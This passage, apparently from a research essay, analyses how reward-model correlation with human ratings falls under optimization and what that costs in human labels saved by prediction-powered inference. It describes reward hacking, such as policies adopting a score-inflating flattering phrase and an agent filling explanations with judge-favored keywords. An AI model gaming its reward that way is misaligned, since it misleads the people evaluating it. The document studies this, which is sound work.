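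Suppose training increases the average length without changing its spread. When the average reaches 2, mean quality has risen by 1.5 points, the slope has fallen to 0.5, and the correlation is 0.35. When it reaches 4, mean quality has risen by 2 points, and both the slope and the correlation are zero. Any further increase lowers mean quality and makes the correlation negative. A more flexible reward model could in principle learn that quality peaks, but only about one reference output in 32,000 lies beyond the peak.

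Ackermann and colleagues ran a toy experiment with the same structure. The policy chose points in a square, the true reward was a bumpy surface over it, and the reward model was a small network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of the policy's points accurately at first, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then fell. The researchers refitted the reward model to its original comparisons, giving more weight to those the current policy was more likely to produce. This made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and three rounds of training brought the policy close to the optimum. They measured ranking accuracy rather than correlation, but both depend on whether higher scores still go with better outputs.

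The evidence from language models is less direct. On a summarization task, two refits raised a small policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model as the judge. However, the experiment also changed the KL penalty to measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and adding the refits raised it to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came without correcting the reward model. Covariate shift is a convincing explanation of the toy result, but these win rates don't measure how much of the fall in a real reward model's accuracy it accounts for.

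### Errors that optimization picks out

Selecting outputs by score favors those whose scores are too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overpaid. In the normal example, the winning score is too high by 0.62 standard deviations at $n=10$ and by about 1 at $n=100$.

This kind of overestimate widens the mean gap without changing the slope or the residual variance. A team that had multiplied the scores by 0.6 from the start would see no gap. The correlation falls for another reason when large errors affect only some outputs.

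Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's outputs contain a flattering phrase that adds three points to the score and nothing to the quality. Everything else is as in the normal example. Before optimization, the phrase lowers the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.57. Optimization with $1/\beta=1.5$ then weights each output by the exponential of 1.5 times its score. The phrase multiplies an output's weight by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, so it now appears in 48% of outputs.

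Mean gold quality rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the same as it would have without the phrase. But about half of the outputs now score three points too high. The slope falls to 0.18, the residual variance rises from 0.67 to 0.89, and the correlation drops to 0.33. The scores also become more spread out, so range restriction doesn't contribute to the drop.

The correlation recovers under still stronger optimization. At $1/\beta=3$ the phrase appears in 99% of outputs, and the correlation is back at 0.57, because a bonus that is nearly constant across outputs barely affects the correlation. But almost all the scores are now three points too high. A team that watched only the correlation might wrongly conclude that the reward model had become trustworthy again.

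Khalaf and colleagues built a harsher case from 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the score rose. If the reversal affects the top 5% of answers, the winner comes from that group 40% of the time with ten candidates and 99% of the time with 100. The slope of true reward against score among the winners must therefore fall from positive to negative as the number of candidates, $n$, grows. In their experiment, mean true reward first rose and then fell.

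### When a few errors are enormous

The flattering phrase added only three points, but Kwa and colleagues studied errors with no such limit. They wrote the proxy score as true quality plus an error and asked what happens if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, where doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed factor, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

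In the earlier toy case of quality plus normal noise, a score of 10 most likely comes from 5 of each. If the error is heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an error of nearly 10 and ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that, when the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. Nearly all the variation in these outputs' scores then comes from error, so the slope and the correlation approach zero. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

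A KL penalty does little to limit optimization of a heavy-tailed score. If the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the total probability of those outputs to one in a thousand adds at least a point to the mean score, at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With normal scores of variance 1, raising the mean by one point takes at least 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues showed that for any heavy-tailed score there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If quality is light-tailed, it can barely improve at such a small divergence.

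Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example from the same paper, quality is normal with variance 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of average quality get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get exact scores. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but a score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large positive error, because outputs with a true quality of 6 are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that expected quality approaches the average as the score rises, although a direct calculation shows it approaching one standard deviation above average. With either limit, quality stops improving while the score keeps rising.

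Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Besides sampling ordinary outputs, they searched for strings of tokens that Starling 7B-alpha would score unusually highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would move the policy more than 13 nats from the Llama model and raise its mean score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the declines in quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed are more likely due to dependence between errors and quality than to heavy tails, so that optimizing for high scores also brings out features that make the outputs worse.

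### Differences between prompts can hide the fall

All the examples so far concern a single prompt or assume that scores mean the same thing for every prompt. A team that collects one output for each of 10,000 prompts computes a *pooled* correlation, which mixes two kinds of variation. Some prompts get better answers than others, whichever answer the policy happens to give. Different answers to the same prompt also vary in quality. The covariance splits accordingly:

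$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar g(x),\bar s(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g,s\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\bar g(x)$ and $\bar s(x)$ are the mean label and mean score for prompt $x$. The last term is the average within-prompt covariance.

A pooled correlation can be high when the reward model is useless for choosing between answers. In this example, three prompts have two answers each, and the ratings are averages over several people:

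| Prompt | Answer A: score | Answer A: rating | Answer B: score | Answer B: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Medium | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The reward model ranks every pair in the wrong order, but the pooled correlation over all six answers is 0.83 because the scores reflect how hard each prompt is. Best-of-2 would choose answer A every time and lower the mean rating from 4.0 to 3.5, even though the correlation among the chosen answers would be exactly 1.

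Optimization can only use score differences between answers to the same prompt, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the winner under best-of-n nor the reweighted policy, where the constant cancels out. It also doesn't affect the reward model's training, since annotators compare answers to the same prompt and, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, comparisons reveal only relative rewards. The overall level of the scores can therefore vary from prompt to prompt. Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt in their constructed example to make sure that the scores were comparable.

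Differences between prompts also reduce the effect of range restriction. In the normal example, if half the variance in both scores and labels comes from differences between prompts, best-of-n shrinks only the other half, the variance within prompts. When the correlation starts at 0.6 both within and between prompts, the within-prompt correlation at $n=100$ again falls to 0.31, but the pooled correlation falls only to 0.50.

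Sampling temperature also affects the measured correlation. Ackermann and colleagues evaluated their policies at a temperature of 0.01, where a language model gives almost the same answer every time. With so little variation within each prompt, a pooled correlation mostly reflects how well the scores track differences between prompts.

The pooled correlation is the right one to use when estimating the mean rating of one checkpoint, and predicting rating differences between prompts saves labels just as predicting differences between answers does. When two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts, most of the differences between prompts cancel out. The saving then depends on how well the reward model distinguishes between answers to the same prompt, an ability that optimization can weaken.

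## What has been measured about the fall?

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiments, a reward model picked the summary that people preferred in 69.7% of pairs before reinforcement learning and 62.3% afterwards. Both figures compare the reward model with human judges, so they are direct evidence of a fall. Much of the other evidence is less direct. Some studies use a larger model as the judge, some report only that mean scores diverged, and some measure correlations among outputs that were not optimized for the scorer.

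### Agreement with people before and after training

The two figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy, so a scorer could not do well just by recognizing the better policy. One policy had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The other had the same training, followed by reinforcement learning against the larger of two reward models until it reached a KL divergence of 14 nats. The table shows how often labelers agreed with each scorer, with standard errors. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

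| Scorer | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| Smaller reward model (1.3 billion) | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE, a word-overlap metric | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |
| Another labeler | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

The larger reward model's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. This happened even though more than 8,000 of the model's training comparisons were between outputs of earlier optimized policies. The same model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time on summaries of news articles, although it was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts. Its accuracy seems to have fallen less on a new kind of text than under optimization.

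These ranking accuracies can be converted to correlations. If the two summaries in a pair appear in random order, each judge picks the first summary half the time, so the correlation between two judges' verdicts is $2a-1$, where $a$ is their rate of agreement. The reward model's correlation with a single labeler therefore fell from 0.39 to 0.25, and the label saving for these verdicts fell from about 16% to 6%.

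Much of the fall is more likely to have happened because the optimized policy's summaries were harder to tell apart than because the policy had learned to exploit its reward model's errors. The smaller reward model, which wasn't used to train this policy, also lost 10.1 points, and ROUGE lost 7.0. The two reward models were trained on the same human comparisons and may share errors, but ROUGE wasn't trained on any comparisons.

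The labelers also agreed with each other less, by 10.4 points, though the standard error is 6.5. Dividing the reward model's correlation with one labeler by the square root of the correlation between two labelers removes the effect of random disagreement. With the reported figures, the corrected correlation falls only from 0.61 to 0.54. Most of the lost accuracy could therefore reflect noisier labels, but the 0.54 is very uncertain. The team in the running example would lose the saving either way, because its labels contain the same noise.

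Labelers' standards can also drift over a long project, which would distort a comparison between early and late policies. To check for this, the researchers had labelers compare an unoptimized policy's summaries with human-written ones in most batches of work. The labelers' preference rate stayed roughly constant.

### When mean scores and quality move in opposite directions

The anti-correlation across policies described in the first section came from a different experiment by the same researchers, with an earlier reward model. The gold labels were again human, but the effect appeared only under extreme optimization. Policies in this experiment reached a KL divergence as high as 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies in the main results. People preferred both of those two policies to the ones that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Ranking accuracy had therefore already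 fallen in a policy that was still much better than its starting point.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) followed language-model policies closely as they were trained to write short stories. The proxies were generative reward models, which read two stories and write a verdict instead of computing a score. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the proxy chose one, and training made the chosen story more probable relative to the other. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

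The researchers saved outputs every ten steps and converted pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a difference in rating corresponds to a probability of winning. In one run, the policy and the proxy each had 4 billion parameters, and the proxy wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

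The two ratings are on separate scales, so the change within each is meaningful but the gap between 1972 and 502 is not. The fitted ratings imply that the proxy would prefer the later policy's story about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. The ratings therefore conflict on whether training was still helping.

The size of the decline is less certain. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320, and starting from a maximum tends to exaggerate any later fall. Ratings also jump between neighboring snapshots. At step 450 the gold rating was 577, which was 76 points higher than at step 460. Even so, a drop from 803 to 577 would be large. The run was not repeated with other random seeds, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how often.

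Other runs in the study were more stable. Across eight matched settings, policies trained by reasoning proxies lost an average of 130 gold points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies whose proxies gave only a verdict. With one verdict-only proxy, making the penalty for leaving the reference policy 50 times weaker raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. Over that range, more optimization led to higher ratings from both judges.

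Accuracy measured in advance poorly predicted which proxy would train the best policy. The reasoning proxies were more accurate than the verdict-only ones on a fixed set of human-written stories, but they produced the lower gold peak in seven of the eight settings. In a separate test, a proxy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. A high correlation on the reference policy's outputs may be just as poor a predictor of how well a proxy holds up under optimization.

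None of these ratings gives the correlation among a single checkpoint's outputs. Raychev and colleagues tried to measure how often proxy and gold agreed on individual verdicts, but they did not rely on the results because their stored records lacked unique identifiers for prompts and responses. They also did not ask people to judge the generated stories. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories from the snapshot that the gold judge rated highest shared the same opening line, which is some reason to doubt its ratings of such stories.

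*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar gap in an automated loop that rewrote a contract-reviewing agent's instructions to raise its score from a language-model judge. The new instructions made the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases full of keywords that the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi writes that the agent got no better at identifying defects, but gives no figure for this, and the compliance test suites contained fewer than 20 cases each. The example shows how a mean score can become inflated, but not a fall in correlation. Like the flattering phrase in the previous section, stock phrases that appear in every explanation could leave the correlation almost unchanged.

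### Do reward models still agree with each other?

Researchers can compare reward models with each other at every checkpoint without collecting human labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They turned each one into five reward models, again using different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, and their accuracy on held-out human comparisons was almost equal. On the Reddit summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

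They trained summarization policies against these reward models and, every 2,000 steps, sampled five summaries for each validation prompt. For each pair of reward models, they computed the *Spearman correlation*, the ordinary correlation of ranks instead of scores. Average agreement fell during training. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining. This tracks the correlation between two proxies during training, without comparing either to a gold label.

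Disagreement between proxies puts only a loose limit on their correlation with people. If two reward models both have a correlation of $\rho$ with human ratings, where $\rho$ is positive, their correlation $c$ with each other must satisfy

$$c\ge 2\rho^2-1.$$

When the correlation $c$ between two reward models is 0.5, each could still have a correlation of up to 0.87 with human ratings. Their agreement can therefore fall a long way without either model becoming worse.

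Reward models can also agree closely and still be wrong. In training for helpful dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% under three of the five reward models and under their average, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all five reward models scored this format higher, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

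The decline looks larger in the best-of-n results, but some of it would occur even if the reward models' correlation never changed, because picking the same winner is harder with more candidates. The largest reward models with different pretraining chose the same winner 78% of the time from two candidate summaries and 26% of the time from 64. Random choices would agree 50% of the time with two candidates and less than 2% with 64.

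The mean scores give a better test of whether the relation between the reward models changed. The winner chosen from 64 candidates scored on average 2.21 points more than a single random summary on the reward model used to choose it. On reward models with different pretraining, it scored 1.68 points more, or 76% as much. The ratio was also 76% with two candidates, and it stayed within half a percentage point of that at every number in between. The straight-line model in the previous section predicts a constant ratio when selection narrows the range of scores without changing the slope. At least up to 64 candidates, or about 3.2 nats, there is little sign that selection found outputs on which the reward models disagreed in a new way.

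Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against proxy reward models of different sizes, then scored the policies with a still larger reward model as the gold judge. With single proxies of the smallest size, mean gold scores rose from −0.97 under the strongest KL penalty to −0.40 under a moderate one, then fell to −1.78 under the weakest, which is Goodhart divergence. With the largest proxies, gold scores showed no such decline on this task, rising from −0.74 to 0.79 and then to 1.73 over the same range of penalties.

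The gold judge may have scored responses too highly because it was trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues re-evaluated the largest proxies with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Experiments that use a larger reward model in place of people may therefore miss errors that the proxy and the gold judge share.

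### High-quality translations are harder to rank

Machine translation has large sets of outputs with detailed human ratings, which are rare in research on reward models. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) used ratings in which human annotators mark every error in a translation. A minor error subtracts one point and a major error subtracts five, so a perfect translation scores zero. They counted a translation as high quality if it scored above −5, which rules out any major error.

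The table gives Spearman correlations between metrics and human scores for English-to-German translation in the 2023 WMT competition. The first column pools translations of different source texts. The second compares only translations of the same source, and the third keeps only sources for which every system produced a high-quality translation. The three columns have matched sample sizes.

| Metric | All translations | Same source | Same source, high quality |
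|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The drop from the first column to the second shows how much of a pooled correlation can come from differences between prompts. BLEU is an exception. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because its designers meant it to compare several translations of one source.

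Every metric they tested showed the drop from the second column to the third. They suggest that a narrow range of scores and frequent ties may explain it. About a quarter of all translations in this dataset had no marked errors, and a metric can't correctly rank two translations that people scored the same.

These results show that a correlation can fall steeply without anyone training a policy against the metric. However, they only partly model training, because Agrawal and colleagues selected translations by human score, whereas an optimizer selects by proxy score. Selecting by human score can't favor outputs that the metric overrates, so the third column probably shows the effect of a narrow quality range without the further damage that exploitation could do.

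### Small samples and outliers

WMT had already reported a similar fall at the level of whole translation systems in its 2019 results. The leading metrics' correlation with human ratings was often around 0.9 across all the systems in a language pair. But for seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation shrank as WMT dropped the worst systems, and it approached zero or turned negative when only the best four were left.

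Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalyzed these results and doubted that high translation quality was the cause. If it were, the correlation among the top systems should have fallen most in the four language pairs where the best systems were close to human performance. It fell for German–English and English–German, but held steady for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality.

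Mathur and colleagues then kept the sample size constant by sliding a window of four or eight systems from the worst to the best. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings among the systems ranked second to fifth, but perfectly negatively among those ranked first to fourth, so replacing one system reversed the result. Across language pairs, they found no consistent trend with quality, and concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle the question.

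A correlation computed over four checkpoints provides almost no evidence about the true correlation, however many outputs went into each checkpoint's mean. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of four is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

Outliers can also inflate the starting correlation. The English–German data contained 22 systems, two of which had unusual human ratings. With all 22, the correlation with human ratings was 0.97 for BLEU and 0.92 for YiSi-2, a metric that needs no human reference translation. Without the two outliers, it was 0.81 for BLEU and −0.01 for YiSi-2. YiSi-2's high correlation had come almost entirely from giving low scores to obviously bad systems. Outliers can also have the opposite effect. For Gujarati–English, removing one raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

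Something similar could happen among a single policy's outputs. Suppose the reference policy sometimes stops mid-sentence, and both people and the reward model give these outputs very low marks, which raises the correlation considerably. If training eliminates these outputs, the correlation falls even though the reward model ranks the remaining ones as well as before. The reward model then saves fewer human labels because the policy has improved.

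Mathur and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fomicheva and Specia, which found that metrics for individual sentences distinguish better between high-quality translations than between low-quality ones. This seems to conflict with the later results from Agrawal and colleagues, but the two studies may differ in how widely quality varied within each group. In the straight-line model, the average level of quality has no effect on the correlation, so good translations that vary widely in quality can be easier to rank than bad ones that are all about equally bad.

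## How fast do the label savings shrink, and when do they turn into a loss?

Because the label saving is the square of the correlation, it shrinks faster than the correlation. A 10% fall in the correlation cuts the saving by 19%, and a fall of about 29% halves it. In OpenAI's summarization experiments, the correlation fell by a little over a third, which cut the saving by about three-fifths.

The saving compares PPI with human labels alone, so it also shrinks when the human-only estimate becomes more precise. A smaller saving therefore doesn't always mean that a team needs more labels.

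### One run at three checkpoints

Suppose the team follows one training run and measures scores and ratings in units of their standard deviations across the reference policy's outputs, so that one unit of rating is 1.5 points. At the start, the slope is 0.6, the score variance is 1 and the residual variance is 0.64. The score then explains 0.36 of the ratings' total variance of 1, so the saving is 36%.

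By the midpoint, the variance of the scores has fallen to 0.34, about what best-of-10 would produce. The score now explains $0.6^2\times0.34$, or 0.12, of a total variance of 0.76, so the saving is 16%. By the end of the run, the slope has also halved, to 0.3, so the score explains only 0.03 of a total variance of 0.67 and the saving is about 5%.

The table gives the standard errors in rating points for 200 labels and abundant scores, with the best weight at each checkpoint.

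| Checkpoint | Label saving | Standard error, human labels only | Standard error, PPI | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36% | 0.106 | 0.085 | 313 |
| Midpoint | 16% | 0.093 | 0.085 | 238 |
| End | 5% | 0.087 | 0.085 | 210 |

With the best weight, PPI removes the part of the ratings that follows the score and leaves only the residual, so the variance of its estimate stays at $0.64/n$. Only the human-only estimate changes. It becomes more precise because outputs with similar scores also differ less in quality, which makes a random sample of 200 less likely to be unusually good or bad.

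The team therefore uses 200 labels per checkpoint throughout. Without the reward model, the same precision would take 313 labels at the start and 210 at the end, so the saving falls from 113 labels per checkpoint to 10.

### When precision really falls

If the residual variance instead doubled from its starting value, to 1.28, while the slope and the score variance stayed the same, the saving would be 22%. That is better than the 16% at the midpoint, but the standard error of the PPI estimate would be 0.120 instead of 0.085, and the team would need 400 labels to get the precision that 200 gave before. A team that tracked only the saving would wrongly rank this situation above the midpoint.

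The flattering phrase from the earlier example causes this kind of loss. As more responses include it, the residual variance rises by about a third, so PPI needs about a third more labels to keep the same margin of error. The total variance of the ratings hardly changes, so human-only estimation remains about as precise as before.

A falling slope can make the ratings less varied or increase the residual variance. In the three-checkpoint run, the ratings became less varied when the slope halved. If quality had instead kept varying as much as at the midpoint, the variation that the score no longer explained would have raised the residual variance to 0.73. The saving would be only slightly smaller, at 4% instead of 5%, but the team would need about 229 labels to match its earlier precision. To plan a budget, the team should therefore track the residual variance in rating units as well as the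 correlation.

### Is there a general rate of decay?

No one appears to have established a general law for how fast the correlation falls. Even in the simple normal model, the rate depends on the optimizer. If the correlation starts at 0.6, best-of-n with seven candidates halves the label saving, at a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. Halving it again takes more than 100 candidates and over 3.6 nats. Exponential reweighting doesn't reduce the saving.

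Most experiments that measure how fast the decline happens track mean quality instead of the correlation, and their results vary widely. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that gold reward did not rise and then fall under best-of-n with up to 256 candidates, or about 4.5 nats of KL divergence. In the project's reinforcement learning pilot, the policy passed 4 nats before the first scheduled check, so the researchers began checking every ten steps.

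How fast the gold score falls also depends on the task. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies against rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, and tested them on a different benchmark in the same field. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score declined more steeply, falling 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

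How a proxy is trained also affects how quickly policies overoptimize it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares proxies that imitate a stronger model's judgments. When a proxy was trained only on the stronger model's numerical scores, policies overoptimized it within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that also learned from the stronger model's written feedback was more robust.

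A more accurate proxy doesn't necessarily stay reliable for longer under optimization. In the story-writing run whose gold rating fell sharply, the proxy agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of a fixed set of pairs. Raychev and colleagues also tested an untrained version of the same proxy, which agreed on 60.0%. The policy optimized against the untrained version had a lower peak gold rating, but by step 460 its rating was about 40 points higher than that of the policy optimized against the trained one. They fitted curves to their results but call the fits descriptive.

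*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a decay law would need. Every 50 training steps, the researchers recorded the KL divergence and how often the proxy and a gold model ranked pairs of the current policy's outputs the same way. These measurements could show how fast agreement decays under one training recipe, though the judge is a model rather than a person. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to predict how much optimizing a given proxy will improve human ratings, but only for small KL divergences. For now, a team has to measure the decay in its own training run.

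### Keeping an outdated weight

PPI with the best weight is never worse than human labels alone, but the best weight changes during training. Suppose the team sets $\lambda$ to 0.6 at the start and never updates it. Its estimates stay unbiased, but their variance, with abundant scores, is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2+(\lambda-b)^2\sigma_s^2}{n},$$

where $b$ is the current slope. The second term in the numerator is the cost of using the wrong weight. Human labels alone have a variance of $(\sigma_e^2+b^2\sigma_s^2)/n$, so a positive weight helps only if $(\lambda-b)^2<b^2$, which means that $\lambda$ must be less than twice the current slope. Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, give the same condition for control variates. The estimate becomes worse than human labels alone once the slope falls below half of $\lambda$.

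At the midpoint of the run, the old weight is still the best one because bunching hasn't changed the slope. By the end, the slope is 0.3, exactly the break-even point, so the old weight saves no labels, although an updated weight would still save 5%. With 9,800 unlabeled outputs instead of an unlimited number, the break-even slope is 0.306, so the old weight already slightly increases the number of labels needed.

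The harm grows if training continues and the slope keeps falling. The table keeps the score variance at 0.34 and the residual variance at 0.64.

| Current slope | 200 labels are worth, old weight of 0.6 | 200 labels are worth, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 238 | 238 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 210 |
| 0 | 168 | 200 |
| −0.3 | 147 | 210 |

The loss is smaller because the scores bunch together. If the score variance were still 1 when the slope reached zero, the old weight would make 200 labels only as useful as 128.

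The same condition applies to a team that never tunes its weight, since on these standardized scores a fixed weight of 1 makes the estimate worse once the slope is below 0.5. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes a related problem in linear regression, where PPI can do worse than labeled data alone if the predictor's coefficients are far from those of the study population. It proposes recalibrating the predictions.

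### Re-estimating the weight from few labels

The obvious solution is to re-estimate the slope at each checkpoint. *PPI++* does this automatically, and according to its abstract, the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". But the proof is asymptotic, so it covers only the limit as the number of labels grows. With few labels, the estimated weight is noisy, and this adds noise to the estimated mean.

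Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the exact cost. For normally distributed ratings and scores, with unlimited unlabeled outputs and a weight estimated from the same $n$ labels as the mean, their formula can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2+\frac{1+\rho^2}{n-1}\right).$$

The last term is the saving lost to tuning. With 200 labels, it is about half a percentage point, which lowers the saving at the end of the run from 4.6% to 4.0%. With 20 labels, it is 5.5 points, which turns the saving into a loss of about 1%.

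PPI then beats human labels alone only if the bracket is below one, which simplifies to

$$\rho^2>\frac{1}{n-2}.$$

With unlimited unlabeled outputs, a reward model saves labels only if its correlation with human judgment exceeds 0.07 with 200 labels, or 0.24 with 20. The threshold for 200 labels is practically the same with 9,800 unlabeled outputs. A plain-language summary of *No Free Lunch* approximates the threshold as one divided by the square root of the number of labels.

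The older theory of control variates gives the same threshold. There, the analyst estimates both the covariance and the score variance from the labeled sample. Under normality the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{n-2}{n-3},$$

which is below $\sigma_g^2/n$ exactly when $\rho^2>1/(n-2)$. Mani and colleagues note the agreement with Lavenberg and Welch's 1981 result. The two formulas differ elsewhere. At a perfect correlation the classical variance is zero, but the other is still $2/(n-1)$ of the human-only variance, because that estimator divides a noisy sample covariance by the exact score variance.

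A harmful weight is hard to notice from the confidence interval. When the same labels determine both the weight and the interval, the usual calculation treats the weight as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues proved that the interval is then narrower than the human-only one even when the estimate is less precise. With 20 labels and a useless score, a team would on average appear to save about 5% while actually losing about 5%.

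*Cross-fitting* removes the bias from tuning. The team splits its labels in half, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. But each weight comes from half as many labels, so under normality the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$ to save any labels. That threshold is 0.10 with 200 labels and 0.35 with 20.

Real data can require more labels than these thresholds suggest. Mani and colleagues tested both versions on predictions from AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. According to the normal formulas, four labels should be enough without splitting and eight with cross-fitting, but the improvements began at 10 and 20 labels, respectively. With 20 labels, the intervals without splitting contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than those from cross-fitting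 or from human labels alone.

Clearing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a useful saving. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict individual people's responses in behavioral experiments and asked whether the predictions could make up for a missing share of the human data. To replace 10% of the planned labels, the squared correlation must exceed 0.10, however many predictions are available. In the imaginary run, the score would pass this test at the midpoint but fail it at the end.

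Random variation in sampling makes it harder for predictions to make up for missing human responses. In one design, Wang and colleagues kept 114 of 128 planned human responses and repeated the sampling 500 times. Even in the experiment with the strongest correlation, 0.26, the predictions did so in only 17.8% of repetitions.

For the team with 200 labels, retuning is usually the better choice. If the score has become useless, retuning could add about half a percent to the variance, while keeping the old weight could add 19%. Under the normal formula, with the score and rating variances from the end of the run, the old weight is better only if the current slope is within about 0.10 of it. With 20 labels, that range widens to about 0.33, so even the weight of 0.6 would do slightly better than a new estimate when the slope is 0.3.

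### Why old labels can't simply join the new ones

Labels from earlier checkpoints can help choose the weight without causing bias, but adding them to the current sample, so that 200 labels from each of five checkpoints become 1,000, can bias the estimate. PPI uses the labeled outputs to correct the scores, and an earlier checkpoint's labels give the correction for that checkpoint's outputs, which may differ from the correction the current outputs need.

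Let $w$ be the share of labels that come from one earlier checkpoint. Since then, the mean score has risen by $\Delta_s$ and the mean rating by $\Delta_g$. For a fixed weight, the pooled estimate has a bias of

$$w\,(\lambda\Delta_s-\Delta_g).$$

In the running case, the average gap between score and rating is zero for the reference policy and 0.4 points for the current checkpoint. If the team combines 200 current labels with 200 from the reference policy at a weight of 1, it subtracts only half of the current gap and estimates an average rating of 5.4 instead of 5.2.

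The additional labels also make this wrong answer look more certain. If the starting correlation is 0.6, the best weight for the rescaled scores is 1. If the residual variance hasn't changed, the 95% margin of error shrinks from 0.17 to 0.12, and the interval contains the true mean only about 9% of the time. More labels from the reference policy would worsen both the bias and the false precision.

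Pooling can hide a decline in quality. In the earlier example of a reward model that scores answers by length, quality peaks when the average length is 4. If training pushes the average to 6, the actual gain in mean quality since the start falls from 2 points to 1.5. An estimate of that gain that takes half its labels from the reference policy would rise from 3 points to 3.75.

There is no bias if the mean rating has risen by exactly $\lambda$ for each point of mean score. This happens in the normal model of best-of-n, where the slope stays the same and is also the best weight. But the team needs labels from the current checkpoint to know whether the old relation still holds.

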